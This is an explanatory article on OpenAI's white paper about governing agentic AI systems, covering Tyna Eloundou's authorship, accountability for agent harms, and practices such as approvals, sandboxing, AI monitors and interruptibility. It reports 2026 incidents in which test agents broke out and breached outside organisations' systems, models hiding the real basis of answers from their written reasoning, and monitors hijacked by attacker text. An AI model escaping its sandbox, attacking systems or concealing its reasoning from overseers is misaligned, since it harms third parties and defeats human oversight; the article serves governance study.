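# Tyna Eloundou and OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems"

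## The paper and Eloundou's part in it

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is a white paper, published by OpenAI in December 2023, about AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues propose seven practices for keeping such systems safe, and argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for any uncompensated direct harm the systems cause. Tyna Eloundou, an OpenAI researcher best known for work on how language models affect jobs, is one of the sixteen authors.

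The paper's opening example is a personal assistant whose user asks for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds vendors, places the orders and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. Unlike an image generator or a question-answering chatbot, which returns one output for each request, it has to choose and carry out a series of actions, some of which spend the user's money.

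A language model by itself only produces text. It can act when the software around it treats some of that text as commands, for instance to run a web search or send an email. Two of OpenAI's products, GPTs and the Assistants API, had begun to work this way, and the company named both in *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a call for grant proposals that accompanied the paper. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose. The Assistants API was a service that let outside programmers build assistants. OpenAI ran the model and connected it to tools, such as an environment for running code, and the programmer added an interface and standing instructions. The paper describes, for example, a scheduling assistant of this kind that sends out meeting invitations.

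Shavit and colleagues wrote the paper mostly with later systems in mind. They thought that OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and they placed more capable agents "on the horizon". They presented their proposals as a first draft. The paper's eighteen pages before the acknowledgements contain 36 bulleted open questions, about five for each proposed practice.

### What counts as an agent

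Shavit and colleagues define a property they call agenticness, which is how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct human supervision. They call a system with a lot of it an agentic AI system, or agent, but they don't draw a line between agents and other AI systems. Agenticness has four components, and they illustrate each with a comparison.

- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Required levels of reliability, speed and safety can be part of the goal. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more goal complexity than a classifier that can only sort the same questions into "law" and "programming".
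- Environmental complexity is how complicated the surroundings are in which the system can succeed. They may span several fields, involve several parties, require work over a long period or call for outside tools. A system that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the new and unexpected. Here the comparison is with people: a rule-based customer-service program has less adaptability than a human representative, who can deal with a request that nobody foresaw.
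- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car with "level 3" automation, which can drive itself under certain circumstances, ranks above a traditional car that needs a driver's constant attention.

The definition has no scale and no rule for weighing one component against another, which leaves some odd cases. A footnote lists Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, among earlier generations of agentic systems, yet a chess-only program is also the paper's example of the lower end of environmental complexity. A regulator who wanted a rule to apply above a certain degree of agenticness would have to supply both the measure and the threshold. This gap matters less for the paper's own purposes, because Shavit and colleagues expect many or all of their practices to hold under other definitions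 too.

The four components explain how a system can become more agentic without a new underlying model. Shavit and colleagues give three examples of additions to a language model. Letting it write out its reasoning before it answers or acts (a "chain of thought") helps with strategy, letting it run code helps with independent execution, and letting it browse the web helps with adaptability. So the company that builds a product around a model helps determine how agentic the product is, along with the company that trained the model.

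Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and moral patienthood, which is the status of a being whose interests count morally. They mention HAL 9000 and Samantha, the talking computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*, as the popular image of an AI agent. A system does not need human-like looks or behaviour to be agentic, although people may more readily see it as an agent if it has them. It does not need a body either, and by this definition many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots. Agenticness is also distinct from high performance on a task and from general ability, though improvements in either may make it possible for a system to work as an agent.

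"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" assumes that an agent can be modeled as having goals, and it counts following a user's instructions as a goal. It generally treats those goals as coming from people. This keeps the discussion practical, because a company can decide which of an assistant's purchases need the user's approval without first settling whether the assistant has a mind.

### The credits

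The PDF lists Eloundou ninth of sixteen authors and marks Shavit, Agarwal and Miles Brundage as lead authors. OpenAI's web page for the paper names the same three lead authors and includes her among thirteen "contributing authors". The only difference between the two lists is that the web page has Andrea Vallone instead of Alex Beutel. Vallone appears in the PDF only in the acknowledgements, among the people thanked for advice and comments, and Beutel does not appear on the web page. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either place.

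Shavit and colleagues do not say who wrote which parts of the paper, so no passage can safely be treated as Eloundou's own view. The passages on economics cite "GPTs are GPTs" (2023), her study with Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock of how many work tasks language models could speed up. The first citation supports the suggestion that productivity gains from AI may be larger if agents can act autonomously. The second is in the discussion of lost jobs, where Shavit and colleagues suggest that more agentic systems may open more jobs and tasks to automation or assistance. These citations are good evidence that her research informed the paper but weak evidence about who drafted those passages, because Mishkin also co-wrote the white paper and anyone at OpenAI writing about AI and work in late 2023 would have had reason to cite the study.

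Eloundou has also written other papers with six of her fifteen co-authors on the white paper. Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Tyna Eloundou*, lists eight works up to April 2025. She worked with Agarwal, Steven Adler and Teddy Lee on a 2022 paper about detecting undesired content, and with Mishkin, Beutel and David Robinson on a 2024 study of fairness in chatbots. The entry doesn't include the white paper, probably because OpenAI released it on its own website.

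### WebGPT

Eloundou had already worked on a system with some features of an agent. *WebGPT*, a December 2021 paper by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, described a version of GPT-3 (an earlier OpenAI language model) that answered questions by looking things up on the web. She was the thirteenth of its eighteen authors.

The researchers gave the model a text-only web browser. To answer a question, the model searched Microsoft's Bing, followed links, scrolled through pages and copied passages that looked useful. Synced's *OpenAI's WebGPT Crawls a Text-Based Web Environment to Achieve Human-Level Performance* (2021) explained that the model continued until it ended the search or reached a limit, then used the passages as references for a written answer. The questions were open-ended and called for a paragraph rather than a yes or no. Synced's headline described the model's performance as human-level.

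Training had two stages, and both depended on people being able to do the same task as the model in the same browser. First the model learned to search and answer by imitating human demonstrations. Then the researchers used human feedback to improve its answers. They required references because evaluators can judge an answer's accuracy more easily with the sources at hand. Contractors supplied the demonstrations and compared answers, and *WebGPT* (2021) states in its acknowledgements that the project would have been impossible without them. The acknowledgements also credit Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models, which browsing was meant to reduce.

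WebGPT was modestly agentic by the white paper's four measures. It chose its own next step, showed some adaptability by changing course after a poor search result, and ran a whole session without a person approving each click. But its goal was always to answer a question, and its actions were ways of finding and quoting text, so a bad session ended in a bad answer. The cake assistant can also buy the wrong groceries and charge them to somebody's card, and most of the white paper's precautions are for errors like that.

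The two projects are still clearly connected. The first benefit of agenticness given in the white paper is that a model that can browse by itself and revise its queries as results come in may give much more accurate answers, particularly about events after its training. That is close to a description of WebGPT. Brundage and Adler are thanked in the 2021 paper for helpful discussions, and Christina Kim and Gretchen Krueger, who co-wrote that paper, are thanked in the white paper. WebGPT's references also anticipate one of the seven practices, letting users see what an agent did and why, although a reference shows only where a claim came from, not why the model chose that source.

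### Eloundou's work since the paper

Within weeks of the white paper, Eloundou was working on a different problem: how the public could influence the behavior of OpenAI's models. In early 2024 VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* introduced her as a researcher on the societal impacts of technology and one of two members of OpenAI's new Collective Alignment team, which was set up to work on this. The other was Teddy Lee, who also co-wrote the white paper. Eloundou conceded that many would call the team's aim a "moonshot". Her remarks in that interview are about democratic input, and no public comment of hers on the white paper has surfaced.

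The team's work led to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, which lists Eloundou first among four core contributors. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from the same effort in *CoVal*, on which Eloundou is third of five authors. The dataset records the participants' choices and their reasons, which are expressed as some 15,000 criteria, across 986 prompts, for what a good answer should do or avoid. When the researchers scored pairs of new answers against the criteria, a participant preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with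 the 50% expected by chance.

This research has one connection to the white paper. Another of the seven practices is to give agents sensible default behaviour when the user has left no instructions, and the public surveys are a way to find out what defaults people want a model to have. But the survey prompts are about what a chatbot should write, for example on universal basic income. Whether an agent should spend money or contact a stranger without asking is a different kind of question, and the survey answers may not apply to it.

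The January 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog shows that Eloundou was publishing with the company then, but it gives no job titles. Her position as of December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### The grant call

OpenAI offered grants for outside research alongside the white paper. It accepted applications from 14 December 2023 to 20 January 2024. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months, and OpenAI could add free use of its models or other services. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academic, non-profit and independent researchers and would not fund commercial products.

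The areas of interest followed the paper, with one for each of the seven practices and a last one for indirect effects such as lost jobs and many agents failing at once. Under most headings, OpenAI turned the paper's open questions into research topics, such as how a user can tell whether the reasoning an agent displays is the reasoning it used, and what should happen when someone stops an agent halfway through a sequence of actions. Applicants could propose other questions about governing agents, but OpenAI wanted results that could influence the development of agents soon, for example within the next twelve months. That favoured tests and prototypes over slower work. A project of at most eight months could try out a way of verifying an agent's identity, but would have little chance of observing how agents affect employment.

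OpenAI planned to notify the selected applicants on 9 February 2024, subject to compliance checks. The page for the call now has a notice that the programme has closed, and it lists no recipients or funded projects. OpenAI disclosed more about its earlier grants for democratic input to AI, the programme Eloundou's team was building on. By the time of the VentureBeat interview, it had published an account of what the ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, had tried.

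## Who should answer for the harm an agent causes

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Accountability can't rest with an AI system alone. They reason that a company has more incentive to spend money on precautions if it expects to pay for the harm. They also want accountability to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm as efficiently as possible, which usually means placing it on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Choosing that party is difficult because several parties shape an agent's behaviour and each controls only part of it.

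### Three parties and a plane ticket

The model developer trains the AI model the agent runs on, and so broadly sets what the agent can do. The system deployer builds and runs the agent around that model, including its tools, standing instructions and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals.

In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer because it made GPT-4. It is also a deployer because it runs the model and its tools, and the company that builds the scheduling app on top of them is the other deployer. The customer who opens a session and enters the scheduling requirements is the user. If the app company also trained the model further on its own data, it would share the role of developer. Shavit and colleagues leave open how two companies in the same role should split its duties, so they don't settle whether OpenAI or the app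 company should answer for a fault in the deployment.

Their main illustration of the problem is a purchase that goes wrong. A user who doesn't live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Instead of shopping locally, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and by the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. Four parties could have prevented this:

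- The model developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following the user's goals.
- The system deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval.
- The user could have refused to let a system with known reliability problems spend money.
- The airline could have required a human's consent to the purchase.

The developer, deployer and user could each have done something to prevent the harm, so each can blame the others. In the worst case, the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented it. Shavit and colleagues propose a set of baseline best practices, precautions that every careful developer, deployer and user would be expected to take. After an accident, a court or an insurer could compare each party's conduct with the baseline and find whose failure to meet it let the harm happen. If the baseline required a user's approval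 for any large non-refundable purchase, a deployer that had left out the approval step would answer for a plane ticket the agent bought without approval. The baseline could also inform legislation, contracts and the legal "standard of care", the level of caution below which a party becomes liable.

The argument doesn't settle who should answer for harm that happens even though everyone took the expected precautions. Precautions reduce accidents without eliminating them, and Shavit and colleagues accept that a developer can't guarantee how a model will behave. If all the parties followed the baseline and the agent bought the ticket anyway, nobody would be at fault under the comparison, yet the principle still requires somebody to answer. Strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless, would solve this problem. Shavit and colleagues don't choose it or any other rule,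 and they wrote that they had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

OpenAI also has an interest here because it is both a developer and a deployer, and a fault-based test protects a company that can show it followed the agreed practices. That is a good reason for somebody other than the developers to have a say in the baseline, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Shavit and colleagues agree that AI developers should not settle these questions alone.

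"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also warns against assigning responsibility by the three roles alone. If a hospital uses an agent to make medical diagnoses, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company markets the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more of it should perhaps fall on the company, which is the deployer. A doctor has the training to catch a bad diagnosis, while a consumer probably bought the app because they lack that training.

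### Tracing an agent to a person

A baseline is little help if nobody can find the person responsible. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an agent to scam somebody. The deployer may be unable to prevent the scam, and the user is the one committing it. The criminal might still be deterred by attributability, one of the paper's seven practices, which means that an agent's action can be traced to a person or organisation that can be held to account. The main proposal is to give each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user behind it. The identifier could also show which model the agent runs on and the model's certifications.

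Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many circumstances and allow anonymity, to limit surveillance of how people use AI. But when dealings involve private data or financial transactions, the other side could demand identification. A bank, for example, could turn away an agent with no identifiable user.

Criminals would have strong incentives to fake the identifiers, as they do with identity checks in finance. Identifiers also don't help people who never deal with the agent. If an agent helps a hacker develop a way to break into other people's computers, the victims can't ask whose agent it was. Shavit and colleagues concede that such cases may need another approach.

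Companies and standards bodies have since turned parts of this idea into working systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them in a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and instead prove both what they are and what the user has allowed them to do.

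Permanent identifiers have turned out to suit some agents poorly, because software increasingly creates an agent for a single task and deletes it soon afterwards. These agents need temporary credentials. China's internet regulator has called for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. This is more centralised than anything in the white paper. But the platform would list information about the product, not its user, so it would be more useful for tracing a faulty agent than for catching a scammer.

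### Other ways to assign responsibility

Some legal scholars would hold the agent itself liable. Shavit and colleagues cite Lawrence Solum and David Vladeck for the proposal to combine legal personhood for agents with mandatory insurance. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and be sued. Under such a scheme, a victim could claim against the agent and collect from its insurer without first proving which company had been careless. The scheme would also cover accidents in which everyone took proper care.

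The proposal to give agents legal personhood depends on insurance. An agent has no money of its own, so without insurance, companies could leave their liabilities with something that can't pay. With insurance, the premium gives companies a reason to be careful, but an insurer that wants to charge careless deployers more has to know what a careful one does. Shavit and colleagues reply along these lines, regarding both personhood with insurance and targeted regulation as attempts to solve the same incentive problem, for which society needs agreed practices in any case. Their reply is convincing about prevention but less so about compensation, because an insurer could start paying victims long before anybody had agreed on baseline practices.

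Another approach begins with the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. A contract that an agent makes within its authority generally binds the principal, the person the agent acts for. Employers are also generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In "Governing AI Agents", the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines how far this law can be applied to AI.

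In the cheesecake case, agency law would focus on the user's instructions, and an order to buy baking supplies hardly authorises a flight to Japan. A human assistant who bought the ticket without authority might have to pay for it and could lose the job. Software has no savings or job to lose, so the usual ways of deterring an agent from misconduct don't work on it. Agency law also mainly covers the principal, the agent and the people they deal with, and doesn't obviously cover a company that trained the agent's model.

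Kolt doesn't think existing law has settled the matter. In *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, he asks whether an AI agent's actions will bind the user in contract and how tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, will divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. But he objects to treating the subject as if no law applied to it, and wants engineers to design technical safeguards that work with the legal rules already in force. Shavit and colleagues start instead with precautions that the parties might agree on and courts could later adopt. They could reply that a judge applying existing rules will often still have to decide what a careful deployer would have done.

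Both approaches work best when somebody knows that harm has occurred. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), including Kolt, consider cases in which nobody does. They describe an agent that a company uses to find, interview and hire staff over a long period. If the agent is biased, a rejected applicant has little chance of noticing, and the worst effects may become apparent only when somebody compares many companies. Chan and colleagues therefore want regulators and others to have "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how.

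Chan and colleagues assess three measures. Identifiers show whether an interaction involves an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs keep a record for later. How much these measures reveal depends on who holds the information. A deployer can generally see everything its agent does, while a flight-booking site sees only the agent's dealings with that site. If people run agents without a deployer, the company that supplies the computing power may be the best source of information. Each measure can be more or less intrusive, and they warn that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They call for further study and do not recommend introducing the measures immediately.

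The white paper overlaps with this a good deal. Three of its seven practices would make an agent's actions readable, monitored or traceable, and it discusses society-wide effects separately from individual harms. But Shavit and colleagues intend the records of an agent's actions mainly for the user and the deployer, which is a weak arrangement if the deployer is under suspicion.

### The 2026 incidents

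In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

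The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are simpler than the cheesecake case in one respect. The company that trained the model also ran the agent and set its task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. The organisations the agents broke into had no part in the tests. By the white paper's principle, the company should answer for any direct harm it has not made good. Shavit and colleagues had also proposed deciding in advance how far the parties would answer for harm after losing control of an agent, to give them a reason to develop stronger controls. Identifiers would have done little for the victims, because a website can't demand identification from an agent that breaks in, as it can from one that wants to do business with it.

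It is less clear that European law reaches the same answer. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops one of the most powerful models must assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. This supports Chan and colleagues' case for visibility, which they extend to agents that a company uses only internally.

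In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc, the investigations could open that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

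The main legal dispute is whether the Act's exemption for research covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. Some lawyers think it does, which would put them outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. A research exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, but an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems does the same damage whether or not it is part of a test.

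Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach in a complaint dated 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny reported in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) that the complaint relies on a state law in force since January. Under that law, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The three verbs roughly match the white paper's model developer, system deployer and user, and the law gives legal force to the idea that an AI system can't be the only one held responsible.

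The law removes only one defence, though. The non-profit also accuses OpenAI of accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", in breach of the state's computer crime law. What the company knew is separate from whether it was running the agents. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the non-profit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

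### How the Singapore report divides the duties

Most commercial agents involve more than one company, so the problem of dividing responsibility remains. Casper and colleagues divide it by task, setting out ten principles for managing agents and listing each party's tasks under them. They split the white paper's deployer role into an agent developer, which builds the agent, and a deployer, which puts it to use. They also give cloud platforms duties of their own.

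| Party | Limiting an agent to what its task requires | Making an agent traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No separate duty | Provide verifiable information about the model and signal major changes to it |
| Agent developer | Restrict permissions to the current task and check access before the agent uses a tool | Build the system that issues credentials and let agents carry proof of who authorised them |
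| Deployer | Adapt the limits to the setting and require new authorisation for anything outside them | Set identity rules for the setting and manage credentials as agents or models change |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks | Provide trusted environments outside which the credentials don't work |

Casper and colleagues also address some of the overlaps that the white paper left open. For example, they assign the duty to keep a running agent isolated from other systems to whoever controls the product that people use. For the scheduling assistant, that duty would fall first on the app company. A model developer that sells the finished product itself has the same duty.

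The report does not give users primary responsibility. This is reasonable for consumers, who can't inspect every step an agent takes, but it also excludes people like the hospital doctor, whom the white paper would sometimes hold responsible. The report assumes that no single actor controls every part of an agent, which fits the 2026 tests poorly because OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled the model, the agent and the task.

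"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends duties but doesn't specify who should pay if a party neglects them. Casper and colleagues think insurance and liability rules could encourage companies to adopt safety practices, but they call the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility "still nascent".

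## How the practices work and how they have held up

Six of the seven practices are ways to prevent harm or stop it early. The seventh, tracing an agent to its user, helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Shavit and colleagues intended the practices to work in layers, so that one might work where another failed. But they wrote that the practices could not fully mitigate the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They also expected attackers hijacking agents to be a significant challenge, but proposed nothing to stop it.

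### Testing an agent before use

Before an agent starts work, the deployer or the user should find out whether it can do the job reliably in the conditions where it will be used. An unreliable agent may be acceptable if the stakes are low, provided the interface gives users the right expectations.

Long tasks are hard to test for because the agent may have to take many correct steps in a row, and small error rates compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. A real agent may notice and repair a mistake, so the calculation underestimates the chance of success on some tasks. But it shows how an agent that looks nearly perfect in a short demonstration can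 fail most of its long jobs.

One remedy is to test the parts of a job separately. A company building an agent on GPT-4 to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. A deployer with too many parts to test could start with the risky ones, such as payments. Even then, an agent that does each part well may not combine them reliably, and it will meet situations that no tester thought of. Shavit and colleagues note that the same problem delayed self-driving cars. They knew of few better options than running the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. They also suggest testing an agent's capacity for harm, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack.

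Companies publish little about the safety tests they run. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies had published scores on capability tests for nine.

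These figures measure disclosure, because the researchers relied on public information and correspondence with the developers and did not test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, but a customer who is supposed to judge whether the agent suits a task can't use them.

When control of an agent is split between companies, the customer's job is harder, because neither the customer nor the supplier can do the whole assessment alone. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses set up their own agents by filling in templates, and runs them on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves.

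### Limits and approvals

Shavit and colleagues would require the user to approve decisions that are too important to leave to an agent even if it rarely gets them wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. They suggest an outright ban on some other actions, such as controlling weapons. A deployer could also make an agent pause at intervals until a person has reviewed its work, so that it doesn't run unattended for longer than intended.

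Approval is only useful if the user understands the action and has time to think about it. A user who faces dozens of requests will give each one a few seconds, and the approval becomes a "rubber stamp". Asking less often gives the user more time for each request but lets more mistakes through. The paper mentions minimum review times as a possible solution, and leaves open whether some actions, such as signing a contract, should always need approval.

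Companies have settled on different compromises about when an agent must ask for approval. Among the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, three tools for programmers asked before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites, required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, which would have given the cheesecake user a chance to refuse the plane ticket. It worked inside a virtual computer whose command line had limited network access. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had no comparable approval step and continued by itself once the user had started it.

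ChatGPT Agent also has a "watch mode" for sensitive places such as financial websites and email. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied the interfaces of 22 agents in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, report that the user has to supervise the agent directly in this mode, and the agent stops taking the regular screenshots it otherwise relies on. This protects private information, but they doubt that the mode guarantees the user's attention. They compare it to Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode, in which a driver can keep both hands on the wheel without concentrating on the road.

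Outright bans don't depend on anyone's attention, but a capable agent may reach a forbidden result through permitted actions. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest controlling an agent's network connections and running it in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. They warn that existing sandboxes might not hold highly capable agents, and the 2026 test incidents have made that warning more credible. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents.

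Feng and colleagues would like interfaces to show whether a sandbox is still intact, which few do. They recommend that regulators start with such features. Companies already benefit commercially from displaying an agent's reasoning, because customers find it useful, but they have less to gain from showing a sandbox's condition. Choosing what to measure is difficult, because with a poor indicator users could trust a sandbox that has already failed.

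### Default behaviour

A user who wants help with a cake won't begin by listing every preference. Shavit and colleagues want developers to fill the gaps with common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. An agent that knows nothing about its user could choose the least disruptive way to achieve the goal. It could also ask when it is unsure, especially if the answer would change what it does. Users could often override the defaults, though an agent might still refuse to cause deliberate harm.

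An agent that asks questions too often is a nuisance, and some of them may touch on private matters. Knowing more about the user also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave better. The paper cites research in which AI systems pandered to what a user seemed to believe instead of giving truthful answers.

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised their agents. Sixteen used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because confidentiality agreements bound developers at other firms. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to establish how common any habit is, but the interviews are detailed.

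These developers didn't trust an agent to decide what they had left unspecified. They drafted plans with it before it wrote any code, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would decide a technical question one way and then, hours later, decide it differently. They also found it hard to judge how much detail to give the agent. One developer told it to use Python even when that seemed obvious. Another asked for a program to plan a trip with a stop on the way, and complained that the agent would build in that particular stop instead of letting the user set the length of any stop.

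Some of the developers also wrote lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Good defaults matter most to the second group, and probably to consumers, who are less likely than professional programmers to draft a plan first.

### Legibility

Legibility is how well a person can see and understand what an agent did and why. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of the agent's actions along with its written chain of thought. A ledger slows the agent down less than approval requests do, so it can cover many more actions. But the user reads about an action only after it has happened, so the paper recommends that actions left for later review be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

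An agent's chain of thought is convenient because people can read it, but it may not reflect what produced the agent's action. The paper cites early research in which models did not always rely on their written reasoning, and warns that users could gain a false sense of security. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is no better, since it will probably make up a plausible account.

Later evidence supports the warning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A user who read that reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence on the answer. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may not apply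 to current agents.

Length is also a problem, because an agent can produce thousands of words for a single action. Most developers in the interview study never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that agents finished quickly and that were easy to check afterwards. That explanation would not apply to an agent that works unattended for a day.

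The developers put more effort into checking finished code, but they took shortcuts there too. They often treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer, who had been new to the programming language Go a month earlier, read every line of a feature written in Go, found that they "looked legit", and released it. Another developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, was stricter and approved every line because colleagues would base decisions on how the code worked.

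Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts may be good enough for a prototype, but they are a weak safety measure because the agent that made the mistake may also have helped write the plan and the tests. The study didn't measure how many mistakes got through.

Many users can see less than these developers could. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six provided summaries of the reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

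### A second AI as monitor

If people can't keep up with an agent's records, another AI system could read them, check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals, and flag anything unexpected. Such a monitor is much faster and cheaper than a person. It may also detect things a person can't see, such as subtle changes made to an image to mislead the agent. Either the deployer or the user could set it up.

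Shavit and colleagues were unsure how valuable AI monitoring would be. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and reads everything the agent writes, it may double the running cost. The cost rises further if the monitor writes out its reasoning. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss some of the agent's errors, although spotting a mistake can be easier than doing the job correctly. Deployers that compete on price will be tempted to spend less on monitoring, and their customers may not notice until something goes wrong.

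Monitoring also threatens privacy. The deployer may have to keep sensitive records of what users asked for, and users who know this may censor themselves. The paper warns that authoritarian governments could use the same monitoring systems for centralised control. Users who run their own monitors would avoid some of these problems, but they would have to pay for them and know how to set them up.

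The hardest technical problem is that the agent and its monitor can fail on the same input. If an attacker's text takes control of the agent, it may also take control of the monitor that reads it, and nobody receives a warning. Using a different model for the monitor might help, but the choice is limited because nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One developer in the interview study gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result if they agreed. This check is easy to run, but two systems with similar training can make the same mistake.

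Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that when a task requires models to reason in writing, they struggle to evade monitors that read that reasoning. Monitoring a chain of thought may therefore be more useful on difficult tasks than the results with hints suggest.

### Stopping an agent

Interruptibility is the ability to stop an agent safely at any time. Shavit and colleagues call it crude but critical. The user should be able to halt one kind of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank account, or shut the agent down completely. If the agent has started other agents to help it, the user should be able to stop those too.

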